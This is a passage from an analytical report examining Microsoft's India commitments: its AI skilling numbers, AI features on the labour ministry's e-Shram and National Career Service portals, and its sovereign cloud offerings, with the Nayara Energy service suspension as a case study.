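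Even if all of those students count towards the 5.6 million, they make up about one in 16,000. Their share of the teaching time would also be small. If everyone else had attended a single six-hour day, they would have received about 34 million hours of training, compared with 560,000 for the micro-degree students.

| Course | Length | People |
|---|---|---|
| Government officers, Uttar Pradesh | one day | not published |
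| Small businesses | 60 days | 6,000 |
| AI Programming Assistant | one year, 1,600 hours | just over 350 |
| All training, January to November 2025 | not published | 5.6 million |

SkillSaksham, a separate digital and AI course, falls between these extremes. It aimed to reach more than 10,000 people at 200 industrial training institutes, which teach trades such as welding and electrical work. *Emerging Technologies and introduction of AIs will help reimagine ITIs* (2024), a press release from the skills ministry (MSDE), reports that Microsoft's Puneet Chandok again spoke of extending training to over 200 of these institutes in November 2024. India has more than 15,000 such institutes and similar colleges, so 200 is little more than 1% of them.

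The micro-degree has the best evidence of leading to jobs. At the institute in Indore, almost 90% of students found work through campus recruitment, in businesses from fast delivery to manufacturing. A recruiter at the staffing company Quess Corp said the students it hires earn Rs 15,000 to Rs 20,000 a month, or about $169 to $225.

These results come from Microsoft's own article, and Indore is only one of 33 institutes. If its class was of average size, 90% of it was about ten people. The graduates Microsoft profiled also had other advantages, and might have done well without the course. Elaine Kiruba, now a digital trainer in Chennai, already had a postgraduate qualification in computer systems. Satyendra Kumar, who founded a sports technology company, had been the top student at his school.

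### The pace needed to reach 20 million

According to TelecomLive's *Microsoft announces major update on India’s AI-skilling programme*, Microsoft trained the 5.6 million people in ten months. That rate, equivalent to 6.7 million a year, is more than two and a half times the rate at which it trained its first 2.4 million. The company has not said whether it found more partners, taught larger groups or shortened the courses.

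The new target requires a much slower pace. If the 5.6 million people already trained count toward the 20 million, Microsoft had 14.4 million left to train after November 2025. It would need to train an average of about 2.8 million a year to finish by the end of 2030.

The deadline is slightly uncertain. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would reach its earlier target "over the next five years", which would end in January 2030. Amanda Craig, who spoke for Microsoft on a panel in February 2026, gave the end of 2030 as the deadline for the 20 million, according to Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The pace needed also depends on whether the 5.6 million count:

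| Reading of the target | People left after November 2025 | Needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million count, deadline end of 2030 | 14.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 5.6 million count, deadline start of 2030 | 14.4 million | 3.5 million |
| 5.6 million do not count, deadline end of 2030 | 20 million | 3.9 million |

All three rates are well below 6.7 million. At its 2025 pace, Microsoft would have reached the old target of 10 million in about July 2026 and would reach 20 million in early 2028. So doubling the target did not require the company to speed up. It could offer longer courses to fewer people each year and still reach 20 million by 2030.

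### A count that has not changed

Microsoft has given the same figure for different periods. In November 2025, it said it had trained 5.6 million people in ten months. In February 2026, Smith and Crampton gave 5.6 million as the number for 2025. The same week, seven weeks into 2026, Craig said Microsoft had trained them "this year". In August, Microsoft again said it had trained 5.6 million since January 2025.

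Microsoft was probably reusing an old figure in its August statement. Otherwise, the company would have trained almost nobody for more than eight months, which is very unlikely. At the slowest rate in the table, the total should have reached about 7.5 million by then. The number of people reported to have found jobs or business opportunities, 125,000, was also the same as in December.

Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer count by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is still on course. Its announcement of the Hyderabad region's opening included a paragraph on training but no updated count.

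### Teachers and small businesses

The largest new part of the programme is Elevate for Educators, which Microsoft launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. It aims to train 2 million teachers and reach 200,000 schools and other institutions by 2030, according to Microsoft (2026). India has nearly 10 million teachers, so the target is about a fifth of them. Elevate for Educators was to start in Delhi's 75 CM Shri schools, which the city government runs.

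India planned to add AI and "computational thinking" to the school curriculum from Grade 3 in the 2026 academic year, so teachers will need some of this knowledge whatever Microsoft does. Microsoft plans to set up training academies, AI labs and similar centres across 25,000 institutions. Its partners include the national school board and the bodies that oversee technical and vocational education.

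Teachers can take free courses, either online at their own pace or with an instructor, and earn a credential that Microsoft developed with the education association ISTE+ASCD. So far Microsoft has promised to "skill" 2 million teachers, which may not mean that all of them will earn the credential. Its count would be easier to interpret if the company reported how many do.

The 2 million teachers count towards the 20 million and would make up 14% of the 14.4 million people left to train. Microsoft also expects the programme to benefit 8 million students, but it is unclear whether they will count too. If they do, teachers and students together would make up more than two thirds of the 14.4 million, and many of the students might count only because their teacher had taken a course.

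In November 2026 Microsoft reported on a much smaller programme for businesses, run with the Indian development organisation Samhita-CGF. The programme was helping 3,000 small firms in Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and the Delhi area use AI through 60 days of training, according to Webindia123's *Microsoft India and Samhita-CGF launch multilingual AI chatbot for small businesses* (2026). About 6,000 people were taking part, two from each firm.

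The partners also introduced a chatbot that gives advice in regional languages, so owners can get help after the training ends. They plan to offer it to small businesses across India but gave no date. They will also write a national guide to adopting AI, based on the participants' experience.

Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft’s small-business AI programme adds a chatbot for after training* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not show how many firms use the chatbot or whether it had made them more productive. Those results would be valuable, and 3,000 firms are few enough for Microsoft to follow up individually. The 6,000 participants are a tiny share of the 20 million target, but they may well get more help than most people counted towards it.

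### The 125,000 jobs and opportunities

In December 2025 Microsoft said its training had "enabled over 125,000 individuals with jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities", about 2.2% of the 5.6 million people trained. Many participants were not looking for work (Singh, for example, already had a government job), so the low percentage does not by itself mean the training failed.

Microsoft did not say how it arrived at the number, which could have come from a survey of participants, reports from its partners or an estimate based on a sample. The terms are also vague. Jui Shrikant Bidaye, a TechSaksham student, got a six-month internship at the technology consulting company Genpact, and it is unclear whether Microsoft counts that as a job.

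"Entrepreneurial opportunities" could mean anything from attending a workshop to running a profitable shop. One Microsoft-backed scheme gives an idea of how much a new business might bring in. It has helped people start 117 very small businesses in Mekaguda and other villages near the Hyderabad data centres, according to IANS's *Microsoft-backed entrepreneurship programme helps create 117 micro-enterprises* (2026). Their combined revenue is about Rs 1.22 million a month, or roughly Rs 10,400 each before costs. That is less than the starting salary of a micro-degree graduate, though it may be welcome extra income for a farming family. The scheme is separate from the AI courses, and IANS did not link it to the 125,000.

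The hardest thing to establish is how many of the 125,000 would have found work anyway. Suppose 1,000 job seekers take a course and 300 of them are working a year later. If 280 of 1,000 similar people who did not take the course also found work, it made a difference for only 20, although a company that counted every participant with a job would report 300.

### Whether short courses help

No independent study appears to have measured whether ADVANTA(I)GE India raises employment or pay, but research on other job training gives reason for caution. In 2017 the World Bank economist David McKenzie reviewed trials of vocational training in developing countries and found that it raised employment by only about two percentage points on average. Most of those courses were much longer than a day, and none taught people to use today's AI tools, so the results may not apply to Microsoft's program.

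Microsoft's research institute is paying academics to study what AI skills and micro-credentials are worth in the job market, but the July 2025 announcement of this work included no results. Microsoft could also run its own test at the institute in Calicut, where the micro-degree attracts nearly twice as many applicants as it has places. If the institute chose among qualified applicants by lottery and followed both those admitted and those turned away for a year, the difference in their employment and pay would show what the course had added.

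Supporters of broad, basic training argue that jobs and pay are too narrow a measure. Singh said a letter that used to take him an hour now takes 40 to 45 minutes, and he writes seven or eight a day. If that holds for every letter, he saves around two hours a day. A good study of employment would find no effect on him, because he kept the same job. But this is one man's estimate in an article Microsoft published, and he might have learned the same tools without a course.

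Craig argued that people struggle to find time for long training programmes. She recommended small incentives to use AI in daily work, along with weekly Copilot tips and hackathons. Smith and Crampton wrote that people in richer countries use AI at about twice the rate of those in the Global South, and compared this gap to the one that unequal access to electricity created in the last century.

Longer courses would also be very hard to provide on this scale. Teaching the micro-degree to 14.4 million people in classes of 30 would take about 96,000 full-time classes a year for five years. A one-day course is a reasonable way to introduce that many people to AI, but it is much less likely to qualify them for a new job. Microsoft's total does not separate people who were introduced to AI from people who were trained for a new job.

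## AI in the labour ministry's portals for informal workers

In December 2025 Microsoft said that adding its AI to two government websites would benefit 310 million informal workers. That figure is the number of people on the labour ministry's register of such workers, whether or not they use the AI. According to *Jobs, security, skills*, Lim's article for Microsoft, most of the AI tools are on a separate job portal, which about 17.8 million people from the register had joined.

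### The register and the job portal

Informal workers typically have no formal contract, regulated working conditions or benefits such as a pension. They include farm labourers, street vendors and domestic workers, and make up about 82% of India's workforce. Many lost their jobs in the cities during the Covid pandemic, when the government had no list of them. In August 2021 the labour ministry opened a national register for them, called e-Shram ("shram" means work in Hindi).

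Anyone aged 16 or over who does informal work can join the labour ministry's e-Shram portal for free, according to the Press Information Bureau's *5 Years of e-Shram Portal* (2026). People who pay income tax or belong to the state-run retirement or health insurance schemes for formal employees cannot join. Workers can use the portal to see which welfare schemes they may qualify for and enrol in some, such as accident insurance that pays Rs 200,000 for an accidental death. Microsoft counted 18 linked schemes in December 2025, while the ministry counted 15 in July 2026. Microsoft may have included related services, such as the link to a pension plan.

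The National Career Service (NCS) is the ministry's job portal. It opened in 2015, serves all jobseekers and lists government and private vacancies. The ministry connected it to e-Shram in 2022 so that informal workers could look for jobs with health insurance or retirement savings.

On 10 December 2025 the ministry and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding about the portals. Microsoft agreed to "encourage" more than 15,000 employers and partners to use NCS, though the ministry used the stronger word "bring" in the headline of its release (Ministry of Labour & Employment, 2025). NCS already had more than 5.4 million registered employers that November, according to an earlier release (Ministry of Labour & Employment, 2025). Another 15,000 would increase that number by less than 0.3%, but they could matter more than that if they hire through the portal.

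This part of Microsoft's promise probably costs the company very little. The government has allocated Rs 244.55 crore to e-Shram for the five financial years from April 2026, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development. That is roughly $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, or about 8 rupees per registered worker. Even if Microsoft paid the whole amount, that would be less than 0.2% of its $17.5 billion commitment.

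### From registration to a job suggestion

Lim describes Rahul Kumar, a 25-year-old from Ghaziabad, near New Delhi, who used to check stock in a cosmetics warehouse. Friends advised him to get a driving licence because drivers earned more. He registered on e-Shram as a driver and within two or three days got a call from a company that ran a fleet of cars. Kumar plans to finish a computer course and search NCS for data entry work.

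Kumar says he got the driving job after an employer phoned him. He had a new licence and was on a register, and nothing in his account involves a language model. The AI tools would matter more for someone who has to write a résumé or search through many vacancies.

Suppose a woman who cooks in private homes wants a steadier job in a canteen. The table follows her through both portals:

| Step | What happens | AI involved |
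|---|---|---|
| Registering on e-Shram | She gives her national identity number, phone number, occupation and skills | Bhashini, the government's AI translation system |
| Getting an account | She receives a 12-digit account number | none described |
| Joining NCS | She signs up for the job portal | Bhashini, if she needs another language |
| Writing a résumé | A tool drafts it from her details | a language model, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service |
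| Checking her skills | A tool compares them with what a job requires | type of AI unclear |
| Getting job suggestions | Software picks vacancies that fit her profile | Azure OpenAI, according to Microsoft |
| Practising an interview | She answers questions in a mock interview | a language model, through Azure OpenAI |

The résumé generator could help a cook who has ten years of experience but does not know how to describe it to an employer. A language model can turn "I cook for three families" into a few clear lines about planning meals and buying food. But it could also add a hygiene certificate that she does not have, so she needs to be able to read and correct the result.

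Microsoft does not explain how the job matching works. One common method uses a model to convert each profile and vacancy into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software can then suggest a job as a "kitchen assistant" to someone who wrote "cook", which a simple word search would miss. Some of the matching on NCS may not use Microsoft's technology. National Career Service's *NCS E Newsletter April 2026* (2026) describes partnerships with other companies that include 150,000 "employer engagements" through AI-enabled matching.

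### Which functions were ready

Microsoft wrote in December 2025 that both portals "now offer" access in several languages, job matching, forecasts of skill demand and automatic résumé creation. Some of these features seem to have arrived later, at least on NCS.

e-Shram did get 22 languages in 2025. They came through Bhashini, which runs on Microsoft's cloud but belongs to the government. The position on NCS is less clear. Lim wrote that Bhashini already translated that portal too, but Microsoft's *A National Intelligence Framework for Informal Workers*, a customer story, says NCS "aims to expand into Hindi and other languages". In March 2026 the parliamentary committee still listed the connection between NCS and Bhashini among proposed measures. By August the ministry was describing it as a recent upgrade, according to IANS's *Over 6.64 crore jobseekers registered on National Career Service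 portal since launch* (2026).

The interview tool was still in development when Lim wrote about it. The National Career Service (NCS) launched an AI Interview Coach in early 2026, according to its *NCS E Newsletter Feb 2026* (2026).

The clearest evidence of forecasting is the Occupational Shortage Index, which the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, launched on 22 November 2026. It compares the demand for workers in each occupation with the supply, according to IANS's *Centre launches NCS ONE Portal, e-Shram module to boost employment* (2026). A cook could use such an index to choose a training course, and a college could use it to decide which courses to offer. Mandaviya also launched a chatbot and a voice bot for NCS that day. IANS did not mention Microsoft, so the company may not have supplied any of these tools.

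### Who the 310 million are

The register held 318.9 million people in August 2026, so Microsoft's figure is a fair count of registrations. Microsoft's figure is about 63% of the 490 million informal workers that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, counts in India. But people register only once, and many did so years before the AI tools existed.

The 17.8 million people who had also joined NCS are about 6% of the 310 million registered workers Microsoft cites. Only they could have used the résumé generator or job matching without signing up for another service, and some of them may never have tried these tools. For the other 94%, the most direct benefit of AI was probably translation by Bhashini, the government's own system.

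Lim also put the total number of people on NCS at about 150 million, which is almost certainly wrong. The ministry counted 60.2 million jobseekers in November 2025 and 66.4 million the following summer.

Microsoft could defend the larger figure as an ambition, since it wrote in the body of its announcement that the project "aims to extend" the benefits of AI to more than 310 million workers, and anyone on the register can join NCS. But in the summary at the top, it wrote that the 310 million were "to benefit", without calling this an aim.

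### How many find work

The government's own figures for the use of NCS in mid-2026 are very far apart:

| Measure | Minister's statement, August 2026 | NCS dashboard, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active jobseekers | 28.9 million | 4,005 |
| Active vacancies | 1.77 million (15 July) | 196,773 |

The dashboard figures come from Business Standard's *Govt job portal vacancies plunge 62% in June, fall to 30-month low* (2026). The minister's count of active jobseekers is more than 7,000 times the dashboard's, so "active" cannot mean the same thing in both counts. It might mean an open account in one and a recent application in the other.

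The dashboard is also too erratic to show whether AI has helped. Its count of vacancies rose from 2,676 in January 2024 to 1.73 million that October, an increase too large to reflect a real change in the labour market. Vinoj Abraham, a professor at the Centre for Development Studies, told Business Standard that NCS used to take in old listings from other sites and from government employment exchanges. The count may have fallen recently partly because this backlog has run out.

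Another economist, Bornali Bhandari of the National Council of Applied Economic Research, was more critical, saying employers "might be digitising and registering on these portals, but they are not hiring". The June figures support her claim. Even if each vacancy came from a different employer, only about one in eight of the 1.54 million active employers on the dashboard had a job to offer. Better matching cannot help the cook if no canteen near her has posted a vacancy.

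The numbers of vacancies and jobseekers do not show how many people found work. Anjali Rawat, a senior official at the labour ministry, told Lim that AI was helping workers "to be part of the formal sector", but Lim did not say how many had joined it.

Parliament's labour committee has complained about this repeatedly. An undated Economic Times story, *Standing committee on labour directs govt to track placement data*, reported that the committee found 3.5 million placements against 19.4 million vacancies, or 18%, and called the result "far from satisfactory". Those placements cover everyone on NCS, including graduates, so they don't show how many informal workers found jobs. The placement figure may also be unreliable. *House panel urges govt to help capture placements* (Rajora, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the committee asked for a "robust verification mechanism" to check that reported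 placements were real.

The committee raised the matter again in March 2026 and asked for placement figures by year, sector and state. The ministry had already told the committee that work had begun on connecting NCS to the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), which manages retirement savings for formal employees. If the cook gets a canteen job and her employer starts paying into the fund, the ministry could match the two records and count her as placed. This would miss people who found better informal work, but it would measure the move into formal jobs that Microsoft says the tools support. In September 2026, Business Standard reported that NCS still did not publish placement figures.

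### The rise in social protection

Microsoft also cited International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that social protection coverage in India grew from 24% of the population in 2019 to 64% in 2025, and wrote that e-Shram had "contributed" to this. The AI functions cannot explain much of the rise, because coverage had already reached 64% when Microsoft announced them, and several were not yet ready.

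e-Shram itself can explain only part of it. The register did not exist in 2019. The ministry puts coverage in 2025 at 64.3%, or 940 million people, which is about three times the number on e-Shram. Suppose all 310 million registered workers had no protection before and gained it only by registering. That would be about 21% of the population, or roughly half of the 40-point increase, leaving their families aside.

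The true contribution is probably much smaller, because registration alone provides no benefit. Eligible people can use the linked schemes whether or not they are on e-Shram, according to the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *Effectiveness and Utilisation of the e-Shram Portal* (2025). Many of them may already have had a ration card or health insurance.

Microsoft's customer story makes a stronger claim, that e-Shram "resulted in" the increase. It measures the increase from 24% in 2021, the year the register opened, whereas the ministry starts from 19% in 2015. The later starting date makes the whole rise appear to have happened while e-Shram was running.

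The ministry's figures for individual schemes do not show an effect of AI either. In August 2025 it counted 151,005,933 registered workers with the main public health insurance, and in July 2026 it counted 151,006,017, according to the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *Social Security for Unorganised Workers Through e-Shram Portal* (2026). The count rose by 84 in almost a year while the register grew by about 8 million, so the ministry has probably not updated its comparison of the register with the insurance database.

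The ministry said in August 2025 that the Quality Council of India was independently evaluating e-Shram. The evaluation began before Microsoft's announcement, so it is unlikely to cover the newer AI tools.

### Exclusion, errors and privacy

Workers need an Aadhaar (national identity) number and a mobile phone number to register. This can be difficult for people who have lost their documents, share a phone or move often for work. Many workers also struggle to read the forms. Most people have registered at one of the country's more than 450,000 common service centres, where staff can enter their details.

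The ministry responds to worries about exclusion by saying that e-Shram is not a "gatekeeper", since people can claim benefits without it. This is a good answer for welfare schemes, provided local officials follow the rule. It doesn't address access to jobs, because someone who cannot use NCS gets no job suggestions from it. The new voice bot could help people who cannot read, if it understands their language.

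Registration does not guarantee benefits. In July 2026 about 245 million of the 318 million registered workers were enrolled in One Nation One Ration Card, which lets families collect subsidised food anywhere in India. Some of the other 73 million earn too much to qualify, but others may be eligible and missing out. Using the data to find them would be valuable and would not require a language model.

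Records of both workers and vacancies can contain errors. Workers declare their own details, and if a clerk picks the wrong occupation, a cook could receive suggestions for construction jobs. Employers can post outdated or false vacancies, and a daily-wage worker who travels to an interview for a job that does not exist can lose a day's income. In March 2026 the parliamentary committee asked the ministry to authenticate employers, recheck vacancies regularly and collect feedback from people who had been hired. In August the ministry listed "improved verification mechanisms" among its upgrades to NCS but did not give an error rate.

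The privacy risk comes from how much information the register combines about each worker. e-Shram can hold a worker's identity number, phone number, occupation and, for migrants, family details. The government shares data with other agencies so they can deliver benefits, and passes construction workers' records to the states. In November 2026 it added a Livelihood Profile, which tracks each worker's income source and five kinds of protection, including food, health and pensions.

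Manoj Kumar Saxena, the official who led the team that built e-Shram, said they chose Microsoft's cloud for its scale, reliability and security. Lim lists encryption and firewalls among the protections. These can keep intruders out but do not limit what an authorised agency or employer does with the data. Kumar was glad when a company phoned him days after he registered, but Lim does not explain how the company got his number.

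## Cloud services meant to keep data under Indian control

When Microsoft announced the $17.5 billion pledge, it also offered Indian customers three sovereign cloud products: Sovereign Public Cloud, Sovereign Private Cloud and Microsoft 365 Local. Microsoft had already presented the range to Europe in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, and it added features worldwide a month before the Indian launch. The products can help a bank keep its data in India, but most of them would do little for a customer that Microsoft cut off, as it did to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025.

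### What Microsoft launched

Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's ordinary Indian regions and adds controls over what customers can do there. One of these is the Sovereign Landing Zone, a ready-made setup with built-in rules. For example, if a bank's policy allows only Indian regions, Azure blocks an engineer from creating a customer database in Singapore. Microsoft still owns and runs the computers the bank rents.

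With Sovereign Private Cloud, the customer or a partner company runs the computers in its own data centre, using a version of Azure called Azure Local. Microsoft (2026) describes a connected and a disconnected mode, which differ in where the control plane runs. The control plane is the software administrators use to create machines, set permissions and apply policies. It stays in a Microsoft cloud region in connected mode but runs on the customer's premises in disconnected mode, so administrators can keep working with no link to Microsoft. Customers can also run AI models on their own hardware through a product called Foundry Local.

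Microsoft 365 Local provides email, document sharing and messaging on Azure Local. It consists of Exchange Server, SharePoint Server and Skype for Business Server, which Microsoft will support until at least 2035, according to techpartner.news' *Microsoft introduces disconnected local instances of Azure, MS365 and Foundry*. A company used to Teams would therefore have to switch to an older messaging program. It would also need its own servers and staff to run them.

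Sovereign Public Cloud and Microsoft 365 Local were available in India at launch. Microsoft wrote only that Sovereign Private Cloud "will support" both connected and disconnected modes, and it announced its disconnected products worldwide in February 2026. In August Microsoft called the new Hyderabad region "sovereign-ready" but named no Indian customer for any of the three products, so it is unclear how many organisations use them.

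In Europe, Microsoft also offers National Partner Clouds, in which a local company runs Microsoft's software. In France, that company is Bleu, which is owned by the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini. Microsoft did not include this option in its India announcement.

### Storage, legal access and the off switch

People use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things: where data is stored, who can lawfully demand a copy, and who can switch the service off. A customer can have sovereignty in one of these senses without the others. A hospital whose records never leave Pune still depends on Microsoft to keep its account open, and an American court may be able to order Microsoft to hand the records over.

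The way each product works suggests these answers:

| Product | Where the data is | Could Microsoft hand it over? | Could Microsoft switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft's Indian regions | yes, unless only the customer can decrypt it | yes |
| Sovereign Private Cloud, connected | customer's or partner's data centre | only what reaches Microsoft's cloud | it could cut off the control plane |
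| Sovereign Private Cloud, disconnected | customer's or partner's data centre | no | not remotely, but it could stop updates and support |
| Copilot processing in India | India, "under normal operations" | yes, if it keeps a copy | yes |

Microsoft 365 Local has the same strengths and weaknesses as the private cloud it runs on. If a partner runs that cloud, the partner poses much the same risks as Microsoft would, because it too could receive a court order or cut the customer off.

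### Copilot requests processed in India

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a contract, the text goes to a data centre that runs a language model. That data centre may be abroad even if the company stores all its files in India. In November 2025 Microsoft promised that by the end of the year customers in India, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom would be able to have their Copilot requests processed in their own country.

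Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether it met that deadline in India. In June 2026 its documentation on where Copilot data is kept listed India among the countries with a storage commitment but did not mention processing, and neither did the August announcement about Hyderabad. Microsoft could still have switched the option on and told customers directly.

The promise applies only "under normal operations", a term Microsoft did not define in either announcement. Exceptions might include periods of high demand. In Europe, Microsoft planned to let Copilot requests go to data centres outside the region, for example in the United States or Australia, when demand exceeded capacity, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*. Nothing shows that this arrangement covers India.

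A footnote limits the promise further, to models hosted on Azure OpenAI. Copilot also offers Claude models from the American company Anthropic, and Microsoft excluded those from its in-country processing commitments. On 7 January 2026, a week after the Indian deadline, Microsoft was due to turn Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside the UK, the European Union (EU) and its close trading partners. India was not on the list of exceptions, so an Indian bank that wanted all its Copilot requests processed in India probably had to turn Claude off. On the day Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion pledge, McCann (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, warned companies with regulatory duties to act before the change. Microsoft described Claude's exclusion from the processing commitments as current, so it may have ended since.

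### The Indian rules that create demand

The strictest rule comes from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. In April 2018 it told payment companies and banks to store full details of every payment only in India, and gave them six months to comply. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within a day. If one side of a payment is in another country, a copy may stay there.

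The central bank has enforced this. In 2021 it stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because they had not complied, and it lifted the last of the three bans in August 2022. That may help explain why Bajaj Finance listed "data residency", the industry's term for keeping data in a particular country, among the benefits of the Hyderabad region.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad except to countries that the government restricts. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of them, so the main duties are due to start in May 2027. Under the rules, the government can also order large data holders to keep certain kinds of personal data in India. Companies that expect such an order may prefer to store the data locally now.

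Both sets of rules mainly govern where data is kept. An ordinary Azure region in India can satisfy the payment rule without any sovereign product, although a landing zone makes an expensive mistake less likely. Since October 2023, the Reserve Bank has also required banks to plan how they would leave a cloud supplier, which is more relevant to the problem Nayara had.

### How Nayara Energy lost its email

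Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat and more than 6,750 petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. The EU sanctioned the refinery on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures over the war in Ukraine. Microsoft then cut Nayara off from Outlook, Teams and its stored files.

The exact day Microsoft cut off Nayara's services is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives Monday 28 July, but Nayara's lawyers were already in court that day, so the cut-off may have come earlier. While cut off, Nayara used the Indian company Rediff for basic email, but this did not restore old messages or files, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

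WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reported Nayara's argument that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required it to suspend service. But Microsoft had reason to be careful, because it does a great deal of business in Europe, where breaking sanctions can lead to heavy penalties.

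On 28 July, the Delhi High Court judge in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025) heard Nayara's lawyers and gave Microsoft's Indian subsidiary two days to respond, but did not order it to restore any services. Microsoft had restored them by the hearing on 30 July, and the court closed the case, leaving both sides' legal arguments open and Nayara free to sue again. On 6 August, the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft its remaining complaints and that Microsoft would address them.

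Nayara later said the court had closed the case "in favour of Nayara Energy", according to WorldECR. That overstates the result, because the judge never decided whether Microsoft had been allowed to cut the service. The lawsuit probably put pressure on Microsoft, but the company itself decided to restore the service. Microsoft said at the time that it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

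The damage is also hard to judge. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reported that Nayara's lawyers told the court of severe operational disruption. Once the service was back, the company said there had been "no disruption to business continuity". The refinery cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

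### Whether the new products would have helped

Sovereign Public Cloud would not have kept Nayara from losing access, because Microsoft can suspend an account just as easily when its data is stored in India. Processing Copilot requests in the country would not have helped either, for the same reason.

A connected private cloud might have helped Nayara for a while. Its files would have been on its own servers, and programs already running there might have kept running, but its administrators would have lost access to the control plane in Microsoft's cloud.

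Disconnected Azure Local with Microsoft 365 Local is the only combination that would probably have kept Nayara's email working, because the servers, old messages and control plane would all have been in its building. Microsoft did not yet offer this combination in July 2025, but Nayara could have run ordinary Exchange servers itself, as many companies did before moving to the cloud. An independent backup of its mail and files would have been a cheaper partial remedy.

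Even a disconnected system needs security fixes and support from its supplier. In another of Nayara's disputes, the German company SAP, which supplies its core business software, suspended support in July 2025 because of the same sanctions. Nayara said that without this support it could not install updates for changes to India's sales tax. It sued SAP in September 2025, and the Delhi High Court refused urgent relief, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

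On 21 September 2026, almost 14 months after the suspension, the court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume support. According to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026), the judge found that the contract put Indian law first and that the subsidiary could provide the support even though its German parent feared prosecution in Europe. The ruling is interim, so the court found only that SAP appeared to be in breach. Jha put it more strongly in *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*, calling the suspension illegal. In November the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order for the support to continue.

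The SAP ruling could help an Indian customer that Microsoft cuts off, because Nayara had signed up with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary too. Much would depend on the wording of the contract and on whether the subsidiary could restore the service by itself. If only engineers at the parent company can reopen an account, an Indian court may have trouble enforcing its order.

*Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, argues that dependence becomes a sovereignty problem when an outsider can interrupt an essential service and India cannot restore it before serious harm follows. By that standard, Nayara's loss of email was more a warning than a sovereignty problem, because Microsoft restored it within days. Fourteen months without support for a refinery's software comes closer to being one.

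### Orders from American courts

The sanctions on Nayara came from Europe, but many critics of American cloud companies worry more about the United States. They argue that Microsoft has to obey American law wherever it puts its servers. The main example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to American law that receives a valid order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad, such as in a Hyderabad data centre.

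Microsoft answers that it gives no government direct access to customers' data. It says it tries to redirect government requests to the customer and challenges orders it considers unlawful. The Irish case, which it fought for more than four years, supports this, but such challenges can fail. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened.

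Encryption offers better protection for some uses. If a bank encrypts its backups and keeps the only key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. Encryption works less well for Copilot, which has to read a contract to summarise it. In disconnected mode, Microsoft holds none of the customer's data, so an American court would have to direct its order at the customer.

Using an Indian supplier would not entirely remove the risk, because a supplier with a large business in the United States could also come under American orders. Storing data in India also makes it easier for Indian police and tax officials to obtain. Customers may disagree with a government that sees this access as part of sovereignty.

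American sanctions could be harder for Microsoft to handle than a request for data. Microsoft was able to discuss Nayara with European officials while it restored the service, but it would have much less room to negotiate with its own government if Washington sanctioned an Indian company. Political pressure in the United States is also growing. In November 2026 President Trump warned American technology companies of significant penalties for building data centres abroad, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the company's foreign sites, according to INDIA New England News' *Microsoft Defends Global Data Center Expansion Amid Trump's Threat of Penalties* (2026).

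### What the Indian government has said and done

The government has welcomed Microsoft's investment while reducing some of its own dependence on foreign software. By October 2025 it had moved about 1.2 million central government email accounts to a platform from Zoho, an Indian software company. It had chosen Zoho in 2023, so the Nayara case did not prompt the move. In Microsoft's December 2025 announcement of the pledge, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the investment and said India was committed to innovation "anchored in trust and sovereignty". The labour ministry's register of informal workers still runs on Azure.

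Nadella also told Indian-origin technology executives in Seattle in September 2026 that "countries need to have control of their knowledge," according to IANS's *India’s AI dividend must reach everyone* (2026). At the same event, India's ambassador to the United States, Vinay Kwatra, listed sovereignty among the principles of India's AI programme. Neither statement commits Microsoft to keeping an Indian customer's service running if a foreign government objects.

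The government's most practical response was to help Nayara keep trading. Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reported that by late September 2025 the refiner's operations and sales were recovering with official support, and that it was working with the State Bank of India on payments in local currency. This support went to one company after the damage had begun. In August 2026, another opinion article, Hindustan Times' *Sanction-proofing India’s interests and autonomy* (2026), called for a permanent office to deal with foreign sanctions, in place of a committee that meets only occasionally.
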